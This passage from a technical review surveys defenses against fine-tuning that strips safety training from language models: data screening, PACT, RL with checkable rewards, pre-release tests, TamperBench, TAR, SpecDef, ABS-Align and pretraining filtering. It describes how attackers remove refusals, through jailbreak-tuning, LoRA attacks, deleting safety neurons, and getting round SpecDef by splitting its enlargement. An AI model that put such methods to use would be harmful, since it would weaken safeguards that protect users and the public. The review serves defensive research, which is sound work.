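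Screening can also serve customers with harmless data, by looking for examples that would weaken refusals by accident. Li and colleagues, who located the refusal-sensitive layers in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, use the activations at the most sensitive layer for this. They average the layer's activations over harmful requests paired with refusals, and again over the same requests paired with harmful answers. Each training example then gets the score

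score = similarity to harmful answers − similarity to refusals,

where similarity is the cosine similarity between activations. A high score marks an example as risky, even if nothing in its text is harmful.

The scores identify damaging data. Training Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 riskiest Alpaca examples raised attack success on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 3.5% to 39.0%. Training on a random 1,000 raised it to 18.5%, and training on the 1,000 safest lowered it to zero. Scoring the whole dataset took half an hour.

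Removing the riskiest examples from a customer's data helped much less. For Llama 3.1 trained on code, attack success on another test was 10.25% with filtering and 14.5% with random selection, and filtering didn't reduce coding accuracy. On math data, attack success was 14.5% either way. Filtering probably helps less because the damage comes from many mildly risky examples as well as a few bad ones, so a filter can't prevent it all without removing much of the dataset. Still, filtering has almost no downside for the customer, and a provider could combine it with any restriction on the weights.

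A provider can also mix its own examples into the customer's data. Amazon does this in Nova Forge, its platform for building specialized models, although the purpose is to preserve general abilities. According to AWS News' *The art and science of hyperparameter optimization on Amazon Nova Forge* (2026), customer data should make up about half of the mixture. A provider could add examples of refusals in the same way. Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to restore refusals in a model damaged by harmless data, so the safety portion might be very small. But a customer with harmful examples would be training the model directly against the provider's refusals.

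Limiting the learning rate is the simplest control to enforce and probably more useful than limiting the rank. AWS already caps the rate for Nova models on Bedrock at 1 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the default. A lower cap would reduce accidental damage to safety training but could leave some customers with a less accurate model.

### Constraining the words that begin refusals

A provider can protect the model's outputs instead of its weights. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) let every weight change but penalize the model for losing its preference for words common in refusals. In principle this avoids the main weakness of freezing, because the penalty applies no matter which weights fine-tuning changes to weaken refusals.

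To find those words, they had a safety-trained Qwen model answer harmful requests and compared its probabilities with those of the base model. For each token v, they computed

d(v) = average of [p_safe(v) − p_base(v)]

over all positions in the answers. The highest-scoring tokens included "I", "cannot" and "but".

They then changed the model's scores for the top 50 tokens as it wrote. Raising these scores cut attack success from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the scores of 50 random tokens had almost no effect. Blocking the top 50 increased attack success only to 41.5%. So these tokens are enough to trigger a refusal, but the model can often refuse without them. The experiment covered only harmful requests, and a model pushed toward "I cannot" at every step might refuse harmless ones too.

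Their training method, PACT, adds a penalty when the fine-tuned model's probabilities for the safety tokens drift from the original model's. The penalty applies throughout each answer and is stronger for tokens with a higher d(v). Harmful training data is a problem for this method because the original model is itself less likely to refuse after the start of a harmful answer. PACT therefore also computes the original model's probabilities without the user's request, and blends the two sets of probabilities.

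Wang and colleagues tested PACT on four models and three tasks, with up to 10% harmful data. Attacks succeeded 5.75% to 9.27% of the time on one set of harmful requests and 13.5% to 29.5% of the time on HarmBench, while task accuracy was close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. PACT is useful against a moderate amount of harmful data, but a model that answers more than a quarter of harmful requests isn't safe.

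The penalty also may not increase when fine-tuning makes all the safety tokens less likely by the same factor. It weights the original model's probabilities for these tokens by d(v), then scales the results to add up to 1. If it also scales the fine-tuned model's probabilities for them to add up to 1, the penalty depends only on the proportions among them. Suppose the safety tokens are "I" and "cannot", and the original model begins an answer with "I" 60% of the time, "cannot" 30% and "Sure" 10%. If fine-tuning changes these to 6%, 3% and 91%, "I" is still twice as likely as "cannot", so the penalty would be no larger than before fine-tuning, even though the model now nearly always begins with "Sure". Adding a penalty for any drop in the safety tokens' total probability would fix this.

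### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

A provider could also stop customers from supplying answers for the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers to problems and a program rewards the correct ones. Training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(new model, original model),

where KL measures how far the new model's answer probabilities have moved from the original's, and β sets how much that movement costs.

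Cho, Song and colleagues argue in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* that this kind of training needn't weaken safety. They show that the ideal result keeps the original model's possible answers and makes the successful ones more likely. Suppose a prompt has four equally likely answers, one for each combination of right or wrong and safe or unsafe. If training makes each right answer twice as likely as each wrong one, the model is right two-thirds of the time, but its answers are still safe half the time. Safety changes only if right answers tend to be more or less safe than wrong ones.

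The proof assumes that the model can reach the ideal answer for each prompt without affecting its answers to others. This assumption leaves out the problem that weight restrictions are meant to solve. Training on a customer's math problems can weaken refusals, even though the problems contain no harmful requests, because the model uses the same weights to solve math problems and to refuse harmful requests.

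In the experiments, the share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.75 points after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given answers. But on the largest of the five safety tests, the only models that became less harmful after reinforcement learning came from a math model that had already answered 62.6% of the requests harmfully. The other four became slightly or moderately more harmful.

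The supervised models had also learned much more. The next table compares the versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using harmful answers from the largest safety test.

| Version | Harmful answers | MATH500 accuracy | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.9% | 81.6% | 13.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 82.2% | 16.7% |
| Supervised, OpenThinker | 27.5% | 93.2% | 60.0% |
| Supervised, s1.1 | 50.3% | 91.6% | 53.3% |

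MATH500 and AIME are sets of competition problems. Reinforcement learning did much less damage here, but it also taught the model very little and used different training data, so these results don't show that it is safer for the same gain in ability. Results from a smaller math model are better evidence for the method. That model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 63.6% to 80.2% while its rate of harmful answers fell from 62.6% to 52.6%, though it was so unsafe to begin with that it had few refusals to lose.

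Reinforcement learning is also only as safe as the reward, because a customer who writes the reward decides what the model learns. Google offers reinforcement learning for Gemini models and lets customers write their own scoring code. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* also lets customers define the grader, but only for o4-mini, whose fine-tuned versions OpenAI scheduled for shutdown in October 2026. To stop deliberate misuse, a provider would have to approve each grader or offer a fixed set, such as exact matches to known math answers. A fixed set like that would exclude customers whose tasks have no single correct answer.

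### Testing the model before release

A provider that keeps the weights can refuse to release an unsafe model, whatever happens during training. Microsoft tests fine-tuned models for harmful responses before customers can deploy them. OpenAI also runs safety tests. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer complained that a dataset that had once passed now failed with the same settings. A reply said OpenAI had released an update to fix the problem.

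Even a stable test gives uncertain results for models near the pass limit. Suppose a provider rejects any model that answers more than 5% of 330 harmful requests. A model whose true rate is exactly 5% would answer 16 or 17 on average, but by chance it could answer anywhere from about 9 to 24. Training adds more variation. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) used 150 fine-tuned checkpoints to examine whether such measurements are repeatable. The provider therefore needs a large test and some margin below the limit.

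Testing a model on a fixed list of requests can also miss harmful behavior that the customer has trained it to show in other situations. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) proposes an AI auditor that uses the training data and the models from before and after fine-tuning to assign a risk score. The researchers ran more than 1,400 audits, covering five harmless fine-tuned models and eight attacks that basic screening of the data couldn't detect, and report that the auditor can detect harmful fine-tuning before deployment.

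If a fine-tuned model fails the safety test but the customer's data looks harmless, the provider can mix the fine-tuned weights with the original ones and run the test again. Kim, Kwak and colleagues found that this mixing reduced attack success with little loss of utility. The provider could also retrain the model with a stricter restriction on the weights. That way, only customers whose models had become less safe would lose accuracy because of the stricter restriction.

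## What weight restrictions mean for open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't make anyone freeze some of them during fine-tuning. Publishing a list of the safety-critical weights might help a company that fine-tunes on harmless data preserve the safety training, but it would also show an attacker which weights to delete.

Hossain and colleagues, who built TamperBench, sort defenses by whether they act before a model's release, during fine-tuning or after it. Freezing, SaLoRA, AsFT and WSR-Tune act during fine-tuning and Safe LoRA acts after it, so they all work only if whoever fine-tunes the model applies them. Open-weight developers therefore have to build their defenses in before release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that these developers also can't control who uses the model or filter its inputs and outputs. The paper found no evidence in public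 disclosures that leading open-weight developers rigorously tested their models with the safeguards removed.

### How 21 models held up

TamperBench covers 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering on each model. Two fine-tuned the model on harmless data, one with full fine-tuning and one with LoRA, and six fine-tuned it on harmful data. The ninth disturbed the model's activations while it ran, without changing its weights.

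They ran 40 trials with different settings for each pairing of model and attack, then kept the most harmful result among the trials that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10%. An automatic judge scored answers from 0 to 1, based on whether they complied with a harmful request and how specific and convincing they were. The table gives the average over all 21 models for the six kinds of harmful fine-tuning. Three of these are forms of "jailbreak-tuning", which combines harmful training data with tricks for getting around refusals.

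| Harmful fine-tuning | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | 0.84 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.82 |
| LoRA | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | 0.79 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, unusual style | 0.76 |
| Multilingual data | 0.76 |

Restricting the update to a low rank barely hindered the attacker. This is better evidence than most comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning, because the search could find settings that suited each method. LoRA also needs fewer computing resources, so an attacker has little reason to use anything else.

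Without the limit on lost ability, full fine-tuning could cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. The limit is approximate because the researchers used only 560 MMLU-Pro questions. Picking the worst of 40 trials also favors results that were high by chance. Neither problem is large enough to explain scores this high on every model.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also made the models more harmful, with little loss of ability. The ordinary version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness score of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after the deliberate attacks. A company that fine-tunes on harmless data should usually get a model that scores below 0.35, because it would choose settings that suit its task, while the search looked for the settings that did the most damage.

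In a smaller set of trials, larger models were no safer after harmful LoRA training. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B.

### RSN-Tune and other defenses in the same test

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defenses to three models and repeated the attacks. One defense, RSN-Tune, strengthens the safety neurons that general language doesn't rely on. With RSN-Tune, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B each had an average harmfulness after deliberate attacks within 0.04 of the undefended version's. Three other defenses, Booster, CRL and SDD, did no better.

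This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' favorable results, which came from fine-tuning on harmless math problems. An attacker's data directly trains the model to give harmful answers, and RSN-Tune doesn't prevent that training from changing the strengthened neurons.

Two more defenses, CTRL and T-Vaccine, damaged the Llama models so badly that they scored 7% to 9% on MMLU-Pro, no better than guessing among its ten options. Harmfulness after the attacks was still at least 0.70.

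The researchers used each defense's default settings, which might have disadvantaged them. They therefore tuned two of the defenses, Booster and a version of TAR, against a much weaker attack that used little training and little harmful data. Tuned Booster cut harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama 3. After a full-strength LoRA attack, harmfulness was still at least 0.82 with every version of both defenses. Better settings may make such defenses useful against a few stray harmful examples, but nothing in these tests suggests they would stop a determined attacker.

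### Training against simulated tampering

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) was an early attempt to build tamper resistance into a language model. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start by giving the model an ordinary safeguard. They then attack the model repeatedly during training and adjust its original weights so that the attacks work less well. The training minimizes

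λ₁ × average of L_tamper(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ).

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack of several harmful fine-tuning steps. L_tamper is low if the attacked model still fails at the harmful task. L_retain is low if the unattacked model still predicts ordinary text well and its activations on that text have barely changed. The two λ values set the balance between resisting attacks and staying useful.

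Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the result of an attack would take a lot of computation. TAR therefore treats the attack as a fixed addition to the weights. It computes which change to the attacked weights would make the attack fail, then applies that change to the original weights. This is an approximation, because a real attack would follow a different path from the new starting point.

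The choice of L_tamper mattered a great deal. When TAR was set to maximize the attacker's loss, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the loss then fell quickly. Tamirisa and colleagues had more success when they trained the attacked model to spread its probability evenly over possible next words, which eventually hindered the simulated attacker throughout the attack.

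"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" applied TAR both to refusals and to knowledge that could help someone make weapons. It measured this knowledge with WMDP, multiple-choice questions about related but less dangerous facts in biology, chemistry and computer security. The paper's first version reported resistance to hundreds of steps of fine-tuning in tests with up to 26 attacks. A later version claimed resistance to 5,000 steps, but reported only a marginal benefit for refusals.

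### Why TAR failed in later tests

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) independently retested the published TAR model for biology, starting with three of the attacks that TAR's developers had used. The developers had reported that two of these failed completely and the third raised accuracy on the biology questions from about 25%, the level of guessing, to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with different random choices, the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the accuracy of the original model without TAR.

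The same problem affected RepNoise, a defense meant to replace a model's representations of harmful material with noise. At two of the three learning rates tested, the attacker's best of five runs made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one. An attacker needs only one successful run, so a defense that works on average can still fail. The average for TAR was also less informative than it looked, because 20 of its developers' 28 biology attacks were variations of ordinary fine-tuning on a single dataset.

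TAR's robustness also depended on how many weights the attacker trained, and in this case restricting the update helped the attacker. TAR's developers reported that LoRA largely broke the safeguard, while full fine-tuning with otherwise identical settings recovered only part of the knowledge. Qi and colleagues reproduced the LoRA result.

One likely reason is that TAR disrupted the beginning of training. Qi and colleagues saw enormous gradients and a sharp rise in the loss during the first few steps of the attacks that TAR resisted best. When they made the start of training more stable, the attack recovered the knowledge consistently. They suspect the large gradients caused destructively large changes to the weights. However, their optimizer, AdamW, limits the size of each step even if the gradient is huge. The loss may instead rise so steeply around TAR's weights that even an ordinary step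 breaks the model. LoRA could avoid much of this by starting from an update of zero and confining it to a few directions. Alternatively, TAR's simulated attacks may have prepared the model poorly for LoRA.

Other tests suggest that TAR had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. An early TAR model scored about 25% on the standard test but more than 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format. A later version fixed that weakness but became too cautious about harmless biology. Fine-tuning that version on data that TAR was supposed to leave unaffected, and that contained no weapons-related material, still restored most of the lost accuracy. Fine-tuning a RepNoise model on a hundred harmless examples also largely restored its harmful answers.

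TAR also made the model perform worse in ordinary use. In TamperBench, the published model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the original model. About 8 points of the loss came from giving answers in the wrong format. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score after an attack by only 0.12. When Hossain and colleagues trained their own TAR models, average harmfulness after deliberate attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and didn't fall on the other two models.

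### Slowing down an attacker

If the shape of the loss can disrupt harmful training, a developer might change that shape deliberately. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to make fine-tuning take as many steps as possible without changing the model's answers.

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and fine-tuning has to bring both to zero. If the loss is ½(a² + b²), gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 does this in one step. If the loss is ½(10,000a² + b²), any learning rate above 0.0002 makes a overshoot zero by more at each step, so training fails. Below that rate, each step reduces b by less than 0.02%, and halving it takes about 3,500 steps. Because both weights share a learning rate, the steep curve along a also slows an attacker's progress on b.

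The SpecDef method creates steep curves by rewriting parts of the model. For example, if a layer multiplies its input by 2, SpecDef could replace it with two layers that multiply by 2,000 and then by 0.001. The output is the same, but adding 0.01 to the second number changes the overall multiplier from 2 to 22. In a real model, SpecDef enlarges the most influential directions of selected weight matrices and inserts extra layers that cancel the enlargement.

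SpecDef changed the model's scores on four general tests by no more than one percentage point. When the enlargement was great enough, harmful fine-tuning broke Llama-3.1-8B at every learning rate that Rosati and colleagues tried, but a smaller enlargement could speed up an attack. SpecDef also hinders all other fine-tuning, such as a school's attempt to turn the model into a tutor, which removes much of the reason to publish a model's weights.

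An attacker who understands the method can get around it. In the simple example, multiplying 2,000 by 0.001 restores the original layer. Rosati and colleagues also prove that a broad class of such defenses has a more general weakness. If the largest enlargement is M, an attacker can spread it over k layers so that none exceeds

M^(1/k).

For instance, an attacker can replace an enlargement by a factor of 1,000,000 with three successive enlargements by a factor of 100. Splitting each enlargement into k smaller ones adds at most (k − 1) × n layers to a model with n layers, so the attacker's work grows only in proportion to k.

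In a test on a model with 360 million weights, the attacker had to make the protected model about four times as large to overcome an enlargement of 100,000, and about ten times as large to overcome one of 10 million. So when the developer increased the enlargement a hundredfold, the attacker's model only had to become about two and a half times as large. That extra size might deter someone with a single small computer, but not a well-funded group.

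Rosati and colleagues also retested earlier defenses intended to keep models from relearning dangerous biology. At most learning rates, the model defended with TAR, one of these defenses, needed roughly three to seven times as many training steps as ordinary Llama 3.1 to reach 60% on WMDP's biology questions. But it still reached that score, and so did models with the other earlier defenses when the researchers varied the learning rate.

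In an experiment with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI with about 20 billion weights, brief LoRA training on a single layer was enough to undo the model's safeguards, so an attacker may have to change very little. The safeguards counted as undone once a small classifier marked more than 60% of the answers as harmful, so the test doesn't measure how useful those answers were. Confining changes to one layer had protected the two OLMo models in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, but it didn't protect gpt-oss-20b.

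### Concentrating safety or spreading it out

If a model's safety training depends on a small, distinct set of weights, a company that runs a fine-tuning service can block changes to those weights. In an open-weight model, such a set is a weakness because anyone who finds it can delete it, as Wei and colleagues did with Llama 2.

*Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) tries to spread safety across more of the model. Its method, ABS-Align, first finds the neurons that react most differently to closely matched harmful and harmless requests. It then switches these neurons off a few at a time, starting with the most important, while training the model to prefer safe answers. By the end of training, the model has to refuse without any of them. ABS-Align then switches them back on, so the model has both the old safety neurons and whatever replaced them.

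The researchers tested the result with three attacks that don't involve fine-tuning. TwinBreak and NeuroStrike look for safety neurons and delete them, and the third attack removes a single direction associated with refusal from the model's activations. Each cell in the table gives harmfulness before and after ABS-Align, on a scale from 0 to 1. The TwinBreak figures use the most harmful answer to each request across five rounds of deletion.

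| Model | TwinBreak | NeuroStrike | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 |

Deleting three times as many neurons raised the TwinBreak scores to only 0.25–0.39. The models also became more resistant to ten kinds of jailbreak prompt, whose average success rates fell from 42–69% to 13–33%. Scores on four tests of general ability changed by less than four points, and truthfulness scores rose for every model. The models refused at most 4% of 100 harmless prompts containing words such as "kill", but ABS-Align's training had included other prompts from the same collection, so this result may not hold for different prompts.

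Some of the improvement came from the additional safety training. In Gemma, that training reduced the TwinBreak score from 0.71 to 0.52 with no neurons switched off, to 0.50 with random neurons switched off, and to 0.23 with the safety neurons gradually switched off. This is good evidence that the choice of neurons mattered. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko didn't directly measure how widely safety was spread afterwards, but inferred the spread from the failure of attacks that target a few components.

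ABS-Align's threat model explicitly excludes harmful fine-tuning, and there is reason to doubt that spreading safety across more neurons would stop it. If an attacker deletes the original safety neurons, their replacements can still produce refusals. But fine-tuning can change both groups at once, or leave both unchanged and strengthen the model's tendency to comply, as it did in Guo and colleagues' tests. Spreading safety might only make an attacker train for longer.

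Spreading refusals across more neurons could make freezing less practical in a fine-tuning service. If twice as many neurons support refusals, the provider may have to freeze twice as many to protect them all, leaving fewer for the customer's task. A company that both sells fine-tuning and publishes its weights may therefore want to distribute refusals differently in each version of its model.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

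A model can't output facts it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about biological threats from the pretraining data, so there was no dangerous knowledge to restrict afterwards.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. The stricter of their two filters removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of warning words. It removed about 8% of the documents for the main part of pretraining and 9% for a final stage with more specialized text. The other filter sent flagged documents from the final stage to a small classifier, which kept those it classified as harmless, reducing the share removed from that stage to 5%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

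The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general ability. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as the post-training defenses in the same experiments withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a defense that trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful material. This supports the view that filtering prevented the models from learning the facts, while circuit breaking only made them harder to reach.

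Rosati and colleagues got a less encouraging result. In their test, a strictly filtered model passed 60% on the biology questions after little more than a hundred steps at one learning rate, but not within about 500 steps at a lower one. O'Brien and colleagues' result may differ partly because of the questions they used. They found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full set, so they used versions designed to remove such shortcuts. Their unfiltered model had scored only about 50% on the full set, so recovering what filtering had removed would not have taken a filtered model past 60%. The model in Rosati and colleagues' test must therefore have learned new facts or better ways to guess.

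The forum post *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the computing for even 10,000 fine-tuning steps would cost an attacker only about $200. Good training data may be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that producing the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and that material for a real weapon could be harder still to assemble. The forum post's author knew of no rigorous study of how tamper resistance changes with a model's size, so results from a 6.9-billion-weight model may not apply to much larger ones.

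An attacker can also supply the missing facts in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, they used it well. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using such passages, but no combination of defenses withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

Filtering also does little to preserve refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data with toxic and other harmful text filtered out, and these didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as complying with harmful requests. A model needs specialized knowledge to explain how to modify a virus, but it can write a threatening letter with the same skills it uses for any other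 letter, and a developer can't filter those out without making the model useless.
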